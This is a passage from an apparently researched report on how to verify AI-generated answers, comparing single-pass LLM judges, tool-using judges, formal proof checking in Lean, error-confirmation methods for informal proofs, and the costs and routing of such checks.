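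Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. If a judge accepted 96% of valid comments and rejected 25% of invalid ones, keeping only the comments it accepted would raise the valid share from 92.5% to just 94%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid ones (83.8%). A majority vote among the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of invalid comments. Rejecting any comment that at least four judges marked invalid raised this to 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of valid comments. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

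These judges assessed comments about code rather than programs, and a comment can identify the bug correctly but suggest a fix that doesn't work. The models were also from 2025 or earlier. Their errors were the opposite of those in VerifierBench, where models wrote programs that rejected too much, possibly because a strict program rejects any solution its author didn't anticipate, while a reader may accept anything that sounds plausible.

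### Reading the record of an attempt

Judges that read can do better with a finer scoring method. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found that a standard judge gave the same score to both attempts in 27% of the Terminal-Bench pairs they tested. Their alternative works in four steps:

1. A model reads the task and the records of two attempts, then scores each attempt on a scale with 20 levels.
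2. The system looks up how likely the model was to give each of the 20 scores, and calculates the average.
3. It repeats this eight times for each of three criteria: whether the attempt meets every requirement, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.
4. It averages the results, compares the attempts in a tournament, and submits the one with the best record.

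The calculation in the second step is

score = Σ (probability of each grade × grade)

Suppose the model is grading on a five-point scale and has a 60% chance of giving one attempt a 5 and a 40% chance of giving it a 4, for an average of 4.6. If those chances are 90% and 10% for another attempt, its average is 4.9. A standard judge that reports the most likely grade would give both a 5.

One of Kwok and colleagues' examples involved speeding up a slow database query without changing its result. Both attempts produced a faster query. The successful one waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. The failed one never made this comparison on the real database. Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed the difference but described it as minor, so its grades were close. The researchers had it judge the pair 100 times with each scoring method:

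| Scoring method | Preferred the successful attempt | Tied | Preferred the failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest grade, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Average grade, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Average grade, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

If ties count as half, agreement rises from 56% to 77%. But the finer method made outright mistakes, which the coarse one never did on this pair. A system that can run another test after a tie might do better with the coarse scores.

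On a larger sample of Terminal-Bench attempts, agreement rose from 73.1% with the coarsest scoring to 77.5% with 20 levels. In a separate test, each of the three criteria alone gave 75–76% agreement, and combining them gave 78.3%.

Kwok and colleagues then used the method to choose which attempt to submit, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier:

| Benchmark | Attempts at each task | Average attempt | Verifier's choice | Perfect choice |
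|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | Five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | One each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

It is impressive that an older model could improve on GPT-5.5's results at all. The verifier achieved 38% of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench, but the absolute gains are small. Terminal-Bench V2 has only 89 tasks, so 3.4 points is about three tasks. On SWE-bench, always submitting Claude Opus 4.5's attempt would have scored 76.8%, and the verifier beat that by only 1.4 points, or seven issues. OpenAI's audit is a reason for caution here too, since a verifier that picks a working fix gets no credit if the benchmark's tests wrongly reject it.

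The method also depends on the agent having run the code. The records include the agent's commands and their output, and one of the three criteria concerns errors in the logs. In the database example, the verifier could prefer the successful attempt because the agent had tested its work in that attempt. These results show that a model can use evidence from running code well, but they provide little evidence of how well it would judge the code alone.

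Relying on an agent's own record is risky because the agent may have tested the wrong thing. Such evidence misled Sun and colleagues' system in two of its Terminal-Bench mistakes.

### Checking explanations of code

A coding assistant also makes claims in prose, for example about why a bug occurs or what a library function returns. These claims can be wrong even when its code works.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Correctness*, collected 732 examples of models reasoning about coding tasks, with expert labels for whether the reasoning was correct. They first tested three existing evaluators and examined 1,069 wrong judgments. In two-thirds of these, the evaluator gave incorrect reasoning a high score.

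One evaluator wrote its own reference answer and compared the reasoning with it. When this method led to a mistake, the evaluator had nearly always accepted faulty reasoning, apparently because its reference contained the same error. The same problem could help explain the APPS results. The detailed GPT-4o prompt, which has the model write its own answer first, worked well on facts but badly on hard programming problems, where GPT-4o's own solution may often have been wrong.

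Li and colleagues then built VERA, an evaluator that uses GPT-4o mini to score the reasoning from 1 to 10. It can search the web when the reasoning contains a technical claim. A second call lowers the score if the task was ambiguous and the reasoning didn't account for this. The table shows how often each method scores correct reasoning above incorrect reasoning. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 50%.

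| Task | Examples | Plain GPT-4o mini judge | VERA without search | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (CoderEval) | 230 | 54% | 65% | 69% |
| Fixing software issues (SWE-bench) | 111 | 51% | 48% | 64% |
| Summarising code (ClassEval) | 139 | 50% | 63% | 71% |
| Finding bugs (DebugBench) | 252 | 53% | 67% | 72% |

On all four sets, removing search hurt VERA more than removing the ambiguity penalty, and Li and colleagues say VERA improves mainly because it checks against evidence. That is clearly true for SWE-bench, where VERA without search did no better than guessing. On the other three sets, search accounts for only about a quarter to a third of VERA's advantage over the plain judge. The ambiguity penalty added at most 3 points, so most of the rest probably came from better scoring instructions.

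The SWE-bench result is also the least certain of the four. Only 21 of its 111 examples contain correct reasoning. The issues come from public projects, so a search might find the actual fix.

VERA searches for evidence but does not run code. This makes sense for a claim about how a library behaves, which is a factual claim even though it appears in a coding task. A router that sent everything labelled "code" to a test runner would not check such claims against the documentation.

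Logic tools can also check an explanation. In Sistla and colleagues' system, a language model turns an agent's prose explanation of its answer into formal facts, such as "this variable is never given a value". A program then checks whether those facts satisfy a condition the user supplied. The system confirmed the agent's reasoning on 13 of 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. In another test, the agent judged whether the code snippets in each of 20 pairs were equivalent, and the system caught 6 of its 8 errors.

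The system checks whether the conclusion follows from the agent's claims, but it doesn't check those claims against the code, which Sistla and colleagues left for future work. The claims can easily be wrong. In one example, the agent assumed that the functions `has_value` and `IsEmpty` always give opposite answers, because their names suggest it. It kept making mistakes about the two snippets even after the researchers showed it the functions' definitions. Running both functions on a suitable input could have exposed the false assumption.

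## Is a single pass enough to check abstract reasoning?

The case for a single pass is strongest when the text contains everything a verifier needs. A verifier can't look up whether Ben lives in the third house of a logic puzzle, and a web search would probably return other puzzles about houses. To check the answer with code, it would first have to translate the puzzle into a program, and it could make a mistake. Single-pass checks also gave larger gains on logic and maths than on knowledge questions. VerifiAgent's tools improved GPT-4o's verdicts on logic by only a point or two.

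However, a verifier can have all the information it needs and still make mistakes. For example, a model needs only the question to multiply two 20-digit numbers, but it can easily drop a digit when it works out the product in writing.

Whether one careful reading is enough depends on the kind of reasoning:

- A calculation applies fixed rules to numbers or symbols, so a program can repeat it.
- A formal proof uses a precise language in which a program can check every step.
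- An informal argument, such as a proof in a maths paper, uses ordinary language and leaves some steps for the reader to fill in.

### Calculation

Writing code helps models calculate only if the code is run. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared code with reasoning in words on 40 algorithmic tasks. Running the code beat reasoning in words by 31.6 percentage points, but the advantage was only 0.15 points when the model wrote code and then worked out the output itself. The experiment tested solving problems rather than checking answers, but a verifier that repeats a calculation faces the same difficulty.

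The program still has to perform the right calculation. Suppose a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount, and a generator adds 20% to $40 and gives the original price as $48. A verifier that runs 40 × 1.2 gets 48 and finds nothing wrong. If it takes 20% off $48 instead, it gets $38.40, which exposes the mistake. (The original price was $50.)

Findeis and colleagues first tested their maths checker, which also uses a code interpreter, on 116 school maths problems from GSM8K that GPT-4o had got wrong. They paired each reference solution with GPT-4o's wrong one. With tools, agreement with the correct labels was only about 56%, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools did better than every version of the system.

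This was an unusually hard test for a system that ran on GPT-4o. If the model misunderstood a problem when solving it, it could easily set up the same wrong calculation when checking it. GPT-4o had also written all the wrong solutions, so the judges may have favoured its style, as they seemed to on the APPS programs. Two of the reference answers were wrong, too few to change the result much.

The tools did much better on RewardMATH, where each of 483 problems came with a correct solution and a randomly chosen wrong one:

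| Judge | Agreement without tools | Agreement with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 87.9% | 92.6% |

The tools added 17 points with the simple prompt but fewer than 5 points, or about 22 problems, with the detailed one. As with long factual answers, a better prompt could provide most of the improvement. Still, the smaller gain is a real improvement over a decent judge. RewardMATH's problems were not chosen because GPT-4o had failed them, which probably explains much of the difference from GSM8K.

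### Training a judge to use code

Findeis and colleagues gave tools to models that had not been specially trained to use them for judging. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to use tools when judging. The result, TIR-Judge, reasons in writing, runs Python, reads the output and continues until it reaches a verdict.

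The training set had about 26,000 examples from maths, code, general reasoning, instruction-following, chat and safety. The reward for each verdict was

reward = C × (0.1 + 0.9 × T)

Here, *C* is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. *T* is 1 if the output has the required format and the code runs without errors in at most three calls. The model therefore earned only a tenth of the full reward for a right verdict with broken code. On chat and safety examples, it could earn the full reward only if it ran no code, so the training included a simple routing rule based on task type.

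The table shows agreement on pairs of answers. RM-R1 and RRM are judges that other researchers trained to reason in writing without tools. The TIR-Judge column shows the version trained on its own successful attempts rather than on a stronger model's.

| Task | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with code | TIR-Judge 8B | RM-R1 7B | RRM 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH) | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% | 91.2% | 94.3% |
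| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 57.3% | 56.0% | 58.5% | 62.6% | 68.4% |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 73.8% | 72.0% | 76.6% | 67.3% | 80.5% |
| Short programs (MBPP-Plus) | 57.8% | 54.3% | 68.8% | 60.5% | 72.8% |
| Instructions with constraints (IFEval) | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 60.2% |
| JudgeBench reasoning | 67.0% | 63.9% | 75.3% | 62.2% | 76.5% |
| JudgeBench knowledge | 65.4% | 64.1% | 66.0% | 64.9% | 68.8% |

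Xu and colleagues conclude that giving an untrained Qwen3 model a code tool makes little difference or does harm. Their averages support this, but the 8-billion-parameter model gained 5 points on competition maths, which were cancelled out by losses on science, exam questions and programs. A router that offered this model the tool only for maths would have kept the gain and avoided the losses.

TIR-Judge improved most on IFEval, where checking an instruction often means counting something. One prompt asked for a letter written in capitals that used the letter O at least 40 times. Without tools, Qwen3-8B counted 23 in one response and 20 in the other, then chose the response with 20, giving as its reason that it had more. TIR-Judge ran a short program that counted 58 and 60, and identified that the response with 60 was not entirely in capitals.

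The gains on GPQA and JudgeBench's knowledge questions were only about a point. That would make sense if the judge was missing facts, since a Python program cannot supply them.

RRM 32B has four times as many parameters as TIR-Judge and scored higher on every task in the table except IFEval, where it was 20 points behind. For abstract reasoning, a developer might therefore do as well by switching to a larger single-pass verifier as by adding code, but a program is still better for counting.

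These judges also had different training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the tool. Xu and colleagues ran a fairer comparison by training another version on the same data without code execution. The version with code was more accurate on reasoning and instruction-following, while the text-only version was slightly better on chat and safety.

Judges also chose among 16 solutions to each of 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The table gives the number of problems solved.

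| Generator | One attempt | Most common answer | RRM 7B's choice | TIR-Judge 8B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6 | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11 | 17 | 19 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 44 | 46 | 47 | 47 |
| Qwen3-32B with thinking | 46 | 50 | 49 | 49 |

TIR-Judge found many correct solutions that the two weaker generators produced only occasionally. With the stronger generators, it did no better than RRM 7B, and neither judge beat simply choosing the most common answer by more than one problem. VerifiAgent also brought little improvement to o3-mini's answers.

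### Formal proof

A proof checker such as Lean removes the need to judge individual steps. The user writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and the program checks that every step follows from the definitions, the accepted rules and earlier results. A language model cannot give the same guarantee by reading the proof, however carefully it does so.

But someone still has to judge whether the formal theorem says what its author meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". (The numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, are a compact set.) Lean accepts three different versions of this as well-formed statements:

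| Formal version, in words | True? | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| In any nonempty compact set, some point has a value at least as high as every other point's. | Yes | Nothing |
| The same, without the word "nonempty". | No | An empty set has no points, so it has no maximum. |
| For each point in a nonempty compact set, some point has a value at least as high. | Yes | It is trivial, because each point's value is as high as itself. |

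The trivial version is more dangerous than the false one, which can't have a valid proof. Lean would accept a very short proof of the trivial version, and anyone who looked only at the verdict might believe the proof established the real theorem.

A more serious example is the October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a Lean proof with their algorithm. For a formula with *n* variables, the running time in OpenAI's paper is 2 raised to a constant multiple of

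n × log log n / √(log n)

As Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, explains, OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower time, with the exponent

n × (log log n)² / √(log n)

Under the hypothesis, the exponent must grow at least in proportion to *n*. Either expression divided by *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so both refute the hypothesis. But a reader who saw that the proof had passed might wrongly assume that Lean had also checked the paper's faster time.

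Another mismatch, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), is that the papers state running times for a model of an ordinary computer, while both Lean proofs used a more theoretical machine. In November, the independent researcher Carlos Toledo reported further machine checks that connect the two machine models, although some of the linking steps are still in prose.

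Anthropic acknowledges in the notes on its proof that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". It kept the file containing the formal statement short so that people could read it, and used AI models to compare the Lean proof with the printed one. A volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. Much of Lean's value is that reading a short statement takes far less work than reading the whole proof.

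A language model can miss errors in abstract reasoning even after several passes. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a library of formal statistics in which three wrong statements survived several rounds of AI review. One used a rectangle as an upper limit on the area under a curve that could rise above the rectangle. The AI agent repeatedly failed to complete the proofs and proposed ever larger rewrites. A person eventually built counterexamples showing that the statements were wrong. The paper recommends that people review each statement before anyone tries to prove it, and again if an agent keeps getting stuck.

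Translating an argument into Lean can also remove the mistake a verifier should catch. In *LeanSide* (2026), a system translated students' proofs one step at a time. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to swap a matrix's rows and columns before multiplying. Lean could not compile the resulting statement, so the system's automatic repair step corrected it, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

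Even when a theorem is translated faithfully, Lean may not have checked the original argument. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which translates proofs from Euclid's *Elements*, points out that Lean accepts any valid proof of a statement. A system given a flawed argument could therefore prove the theorem a different way and pass. This doesn't matter if the user only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it makes the check useless for grading a student's reasoning.

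A similar problem arises when a question asks for an answer rather than a proof. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) notes that Lean does not check whether anyone has derived the answer. For example, if a question asks for all solutions to an equation, "the set of all solutions" is provably correct but doesn't tell the user what the solutions are.

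*FaithSieve* (2026) offers a sensible compromise by using Lean to check individual steps of an informal proof. It treats a formal result as strong evidence only if the Lean statement matches the step.

### Informal arguments

Translating a research proof into Lean takes a lot of work, so most mathematical arguments still need a reader. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye et al., 2026) compared several ways for language models to check these arguments without a proof checker or a reference solution.

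The intended user is an expert with a large pile of AI-written proofs, few of them valid. A good verifier rejects as many invalid proofs as possible but almost never a valid one. To find one valid proof, the expert must read, on average, one divided by the verifier's precision. Suppose 5% of the proofs are valid and the verifier accepts 95% of those. If it rejects 38% of the invalid proofs, the expert reads about 13 proofs for each valid one. If it rejects 70%, the expert reads about 7.

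Nie and colleagues' system, OSVerify, separates looking for errors from confirming them:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts, and splits each part again if it is still long enough.
2. For the whole solution and for each part, a model lists possible errors. It always has the full solution in front of it, because a step can look wrong out of context.
3. A model considers each proposed error 16 times. Each time, it decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
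4. The solution's score is the share of "serious" votes for its worst error. The system rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

A mistake can be hard to find but easy to confirm. One proof in the test data concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. It included the false claim that every cut must run all the way across. If a square is divided into a top half and two bottom quarters, for example, the vertical cut stops halfway up. Experts had originally labeled the whole proof correct, but Nie and colleagues changed this label and four others after rechecking the data.

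The study measured the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected when it could reject at most 5% of the valid ones. It used gpt-oss-120b and gpt-5-mini as verifiers because stronger models might solve the problems themselves. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain solutions to competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains solutions to 20 research problems.

| Verifier model | Test set | Single pass | 16 votes | OSVerify | OSVerify with training |
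|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Putnam100 | 0% | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Hard2Verify | 54% | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-120b | FirstProof-Eval | 0% | 36% | 58% | 62% |
| gpt-5-mini | Putnam100 | 0% | 58% | 83% | Not tested |
| gpt-5-mini | Hard2Verify | 66% | 83% | 86% | Not tested |
| gpt-5-mini | FirstProof-Eval | 0% | 43% | 60% | Not tested |

The zeros make a single pass look worse than it is. A single pass gives one verdict with no threshold to adjust, so Nie and colleagues treated it as accepting everything if it rejected more than 5% of the valid solutions. When they raised the limit to 10%, gpt-5-mini's single pass rejected 63% of the invalid Putnam solutions and 43% of the invalid research solutions. Voting rejected 75% and 49%, and OSVerify 87% and 65%. Some of voting's advantage at the 5% limit therefore comes from having an adjustable threshold rather than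 from catching more errors.

Adding more votes soon stops helping. With gpt-oss-120b, going from 16 votes to 64 changed the share of invalid Putnam solutions rejected from 41% to 40% and made no difference on the research problems. Repeated votes average out a model's random mistakes, but they can't catch an error that the model misses every time.

The rule for combining votes matters too. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) proposes rejecting a proof if any of several checks finds an error, and reports that this improves verification more efficiently than longer reasoning. This rule makes sense when accepting a bad proof is much worse than rejecting a good one. But wrong rejections add up over 16 checks, as they do over the facts in a biography, and in Nie and colleagues' tests the rule almost always exceeded the 5% limit. The opposite rule, which rejects a solution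 only if all 16 checks reject it, caught between 20% and 51% of invalid solutions.

OSVerify also rejects a solution for a single error, but only after repeated votes confirm it. This confirmation matters because a model that checks every part of a proof for errors will also report some that aren't there.

OSVerify makes many more calls than a single pass, so Nie and colleagues also compared methods with equal budgets of tokens (word fragments), counting those the models read and those they wrote. With a budget of about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution and the 5% limit, voting rejected 41% of invalid solutions, OSVerify 86%, and the trained version 95%. This is strong evidence that extra computation is better used to find and test specific errors than to ask for the same overall verdict again.

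The exact figures are probably too favourable to OSVerify. Nie and colleagues reported the settings that did best on the test data for each budget, and OSVerify had more settings to choose from. The test sets are also small. Putnam100 has 50 valid solutions, so the 5% limit allows only two wrong rejections.

A separate test avoided part of this problem by setting the threshold on 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid Putnam solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. Voting rejected nothing, because the only threshold that met the target was higher than any possible score. With a looser target of 10%, voting rejected 17 invalid solutions and OSVerify rejected 47. OSVerify's advantage is therefore large even with a threshold that a developer could set in practice.

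The method in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) divides proofs differently, checking each as a series of self-contained blocks. When Nie and colleagues combined it with voting on Hard2Verify, it rejected 90% of invalid solutions at the 5% limit, compared with 85% for OSVerify's own procedure. Adding OSVerify's confirmation step raised the 90% to 94%, so confirming errors helps with more than one way of finding them.

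Nie and colleagues ran the same approach on frontier models to check 11 OpenAI preprints. Human experts confirmed mistakes it found in all 11, although the main conclusions held after revision. In a paper on the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, it found a mistake that the human readers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. Those rounds used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro, so a stronger model doesn't remove the need to look for specific errors. These cases don't show how many false alarms an expert would have to read.

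### When one pass is enough

A single pass works best when the verifier only has to compare a final answer with an answer key. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 3,989 advanced science and maths questions answered by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Each verifier had the reference answer, so the results give little evidence of how well verifiers judge an argument unaided. The table shows the share of correct verdicts when the verifier saw the full answer and could write up to about 4,000 tokens.

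| Verifier | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B-C, trained for this task | 83% | 94% | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B, general | 85% | 97% | 93% | 84% | 91% |
| Qwen3-32B, general | 75% | 96% | 84% | 83% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, general | 78% | 87% | 89% | 55% | 82% |

The best general model matched the best specialised one overall, but a larger general model would have been a mistake here. The specialised models were too strict in maths. None of the four xVerify models accepted more than 65% of the correct answers, while Qwen3-14B accepted 80%. *VerifyBench* recommends filtering with a general model first and then using a specialised one, but this wouldn't recover correct answers that the first model had rejected.

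Even with an answer key, a verifier may need to do some reasoning. In one physics question, the reference answer was y = (2/3)x − 20/3 and the generator wrote x = (3/2)y + 10. It takes a little algebra to see that these describe the same line. With an eight-token limit, the Qwen3 models gave no usable verdicts, so a single pass should at least allow enough tokens for reasoning.

One pass is a reasonable default for checking whether answers match and for short logical arguments, where tools have added little. If the argument depends on arithmetic or counting, the verifier should run the calculation and test the answer against the original question rather than just repeat the generator's calculations. For a long informal proof, it should look for specific errors and confirm each one, since asking for more overall verdicts soon stops helping. If a formal proof exists, Lean should check the steps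 and a person should read the statement being proved. To choose between these checks, the router needs a more specific label than "reasoning".

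## What does each check cost, and when is the extra cost worth paying?

Anyone who runs a check may have to pay for five things:

1. Tokens, which a model reads and writes.
2. Tool calls, such as web searches or computer time for running code.
3. Waiting, if a user or an agent can't continue without the verdict.
4. Set-up, such as writing tests or collecting examples to train a router.
5. Wrong verdicts, which let mistakes through or throw away good work.

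A single-pass check costs little beyond its tokens. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) estimates that using GPT-4.1 to judge one turn of a conversation costs 1.4 cents, based on reading about 3,000 tokens at $3 per million and writing about 400 at $12 per million. Checks that read more text cost more. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), checking whether a shopping agent had used its tools correctly took nearly 20,000 tokens per call and cost about 7 cents per conversation.

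Searching adds a fee. An Anthropic price list from the time of Claude Haiku 4.5 gives $10 per 1,000 web searches, or one cent each. At that price, SAFE's 107 searches per answer would cost $1.07, and EAVer's three would cost 3 cents. Search results also use tokens. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a basic search gives the model every result, relevant or not, while a newer version has the model filter the results with code first.

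Running code is much cheaper, at 5 cents an hour after 50 free hours a day. The main expense is usually the tokens the model uses to write the code and read its output.

Setup costs matter less the more often a developer uses the check. A test suite that takes $500 of someone's time to write adds $5 to each of 100 checks, but only 5 cents to each of 10,000.

### The cost rule

It is worth using the dearer of two checks when

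added chance of a correct verdict × value of a correct verdict > added cost

The value of a correct verdict is how much better off it leaves the user than a wrong one would. *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) derives a formal version of the rule, in which an agent should use outside verification only if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. The paper traces the idea to 1966 work on the value of information.

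Using one value for every verdict is a simplification, because a wrong acceptance and a wrong rejection rarely do the same harm. For OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz gives a rule that counts several costs separately. The benefit of reporting a possible bug is

P(correct) × value saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take up 60 minutes of a developer's time later, reading the report takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. The reviewer should report anything with more than a 23% chance of being a real bug. For a small flaw that would take up only 12 minutes, the chance has to be above 88%.

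The right balance between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms also depends on how the developer uses the verdicts. Trębacz accepts more false alarms when the verdicts help train a model, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more there. A deployed code reviewer needs to raise fewer, because programmers will ignore it if it raises too many.

Even a cheap check wastes money if its result can't change what happens next. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves this for an agent deciding whether to act on something it remembers. Suppose a publisher will print an answer only if the chance of a mistake is below 1%. In the first section's worked example, about 4% of the strong generator's answers that passed the check were still wrong. That is above the publisher's limit, so the publisher would reject even the answers that passed and has no reason to run the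 check.

### An example with 300 answers

The numbers in this example are invented. A system has to check 100 factual answers, 100 pieces of code and 100 pieces of reasoning. A single-pass check costs 1 unit and a tool-using check costs 10, so using tools on all 100 items of one type costs an extra 900 units.

| Type | Correct verdicts, single pass | Correct verdicts, tools | Cost of each extra correct verdict |
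|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 70 | 85 | 60 units |
| Code | 70 | 90 | 45 units |
| Reasoning | 80 | 80 | No extra correct verdicts |

If a correct verdict is worth 50 units, the system should use tools only for code. The next table compares the net value of this policy with that of others. Net value is the number of correct verdicts times the value of each, minus the cost of the checks.

| Policy | Correct verdicts | Cost | Net value at 50 units each | Net value at 100 | Net value at 500 |
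|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass for everything | 220 | 300 | 10,700 | 21,700 | 109,700 |
| Tools for everything | 255 | 3,000 | 9,750 | 22,500 | 124,500 |
| Tools for code only | 240 | 1,200 | 10,800 | 22,800 | 118,800 |
| Tools for facts and code | 255 | 2,100 | 10,650 | 23,400 | 125,400 |
| Tools for facts and code, with 10% of each type misrouted | 251.5 | 2,010 | 10,565 | 23,140 | 123,740 |

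Using tools only for factual and coding checks gives as many correct verdicts as using them for every check, and costs 900 units less. But if a correct verdict is worth only 50 units, this policy is slightly worse than never using tools, because using them for factual checks costs more than the extra correct verdicts are worth.

Misrouting loses 3.5 correct verdicts but lowers the total cost, because it sends 20 answers to the cheap check by mistake and only 10 to the expensive one. Once a correct verdict is worth more than about 283 units, using tools for every answer is better than using this imperfect router. A developer with a lot at stake may therefore be better off without a router, even one that is right 90% of the time.

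The table also leaves out the router's cost. If the router made one language-model call per answer at 1 unit each, it would use up a third of the 900 units saved.

Averages for each task type can hide better options. Suppose all 15 extra correct verdicts on facts came from 30 obscure claims that the router could recognise. Using tools on only those claims would cost an extra 270 units, or 18 for each extra correct verdict, so it would be worthwhile even if a correct verdict were worth only 50 units.

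### BudgetVerify: paying only for answers that benefit

*BudgetVerify* (Jenq and Shen, 2026) tested a router that predicts which answers would benefit from a check. It works within one kind of task, so it routes by expected benefit rather than by task type. The task is FinQA, a set of 8,281 questions about company financial reports. Each question comes with a table and some text, and many require arithmetic, such as calculating a ratio or a percentage change.

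A model first answers the question, and the router then chooses one of three tiers:

| Tier | What the system does with the answer |
|---|---|
| Low | It returns the answer without checking it. |
| Mid | A verifier keeps the answer unless it finds an obvious slip, such as a miscopied figure. It does not solve the problem again. |
| High | A verifier solves the problem without seeing the answer, and a calculator program does the arithmetic. The system checks that the figures appear in the report, then compares the two answers and decides which to keep. |

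The verifiers can correct an answer as well as judge it, so Jenq and Shen measured the accuracy of the final answers. The router tries to maximise the average of

correct − λ × cost

Here, *correct* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, *cost* is the number of tokens used, and the weight λ sets how much each token matters. The formula is the cost rule in another form, with a correct answer worth 1/λ tokens. *Doing More with Less*, a 2026 survey of routing by Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, uses the same formula for systems that choose between language models, with any measure of quality in place of *correct*. It notes that the cost could also be waiting time or energy, although most systems try to reduce the price of tokens.

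To train the router, Jenq and Shen ran all three tiers on the training questions and labelled each question with the highest-scoring tier. Suppose the tiers cost 1, 1.5 and 3 units, and only the high tier gets a question right. If λ is 0.1, the high tier scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the low tier scores −0.1, so the label is "high". If λ is 0.6, the high tier scores −0.8 and the low tier scores −0.6, so the label is "low" even though the unchecked answer is wrong.

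When no tier can get a question right, the label is also "low", because the cheapest failure has the best score. This saves money, but an unchecked answer isn't necessarily safe. The router may have skipped the check because it wouldn't help.

The router has only the information available before any check:

- The question, including its length, the periods it mentions and words such as "margin".
- The report, including the size of its table and how many numbers it contains.
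- The generated answer, including its unit, its formula and the model's stated confidence.
- Warning signs, such as an answer in dollars to a question about a percentage.

Jenq and Shen tested GPT-5.4, its mini and nano versions, and three Qwen models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. Each model checked its own answers, which Lu and colleagues found to be the least helpful pairing for single-pass checks. For each model, Jenq and Shen trained routers at 26 values of λ using four kinds of classifier, then tested them on 1,147 questions.

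The paper plots accuracy against tokens used without giving percentages, but the pattern was the same for all six models. The routers did better than no verification and generally better than always using the mid tier. They came close to the accuracy of always using the high tier with fewer tokens, and in some cases matched or exceeded it, perhaps because the high tier sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. The first tokens used for verification improved accuracy most, and additional tokens helped less and less.

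The stronger models had fewer mistakes to fix, so their routers were useful mainly for avoiding unnecessary checks. The weaker models gained more accuracy. The best classifier was usually TabFM, a model already trained on other tables of data. The worst was a simple decision tree, so a few hand-written rules would probably not work as well.

These results probably overstate the benefit of routing a little. The plotted frontier shows only the routers that did best on the test, but a developer would have to choose one before seeing those results. The comparison also counts only tokens and omits the compute used to run every tier on thousands of training questions.

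BudgetVerify is good evidence for choosing how much to check each answer, but not for choosing by task type. Its questions are all financial, so a router that used only task type would assign them all to the same tier.

### What checks have cost in practice

Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Fara-7B*, used LLM judges to filter training data for a small model that operates a web browser. Agents attempted web tasks, and three judges then checked each attempt. One read the actions and the final answer, another scored the attempt against a list of criteria, and the third examined screenshots. The researchers estimated the cost per attempt from the tokens used in 600 of them:

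| Step | o4-mini | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempting the task | $0.57 | $1.03 | $0.94 |
| Judging the actions and answer | Under $0.01 | Under $0.01 | Under $0.01 |
| Judging against criteria | $0.01 | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Judging the screenshots | $0.01 | $0.02 | $0.02 |

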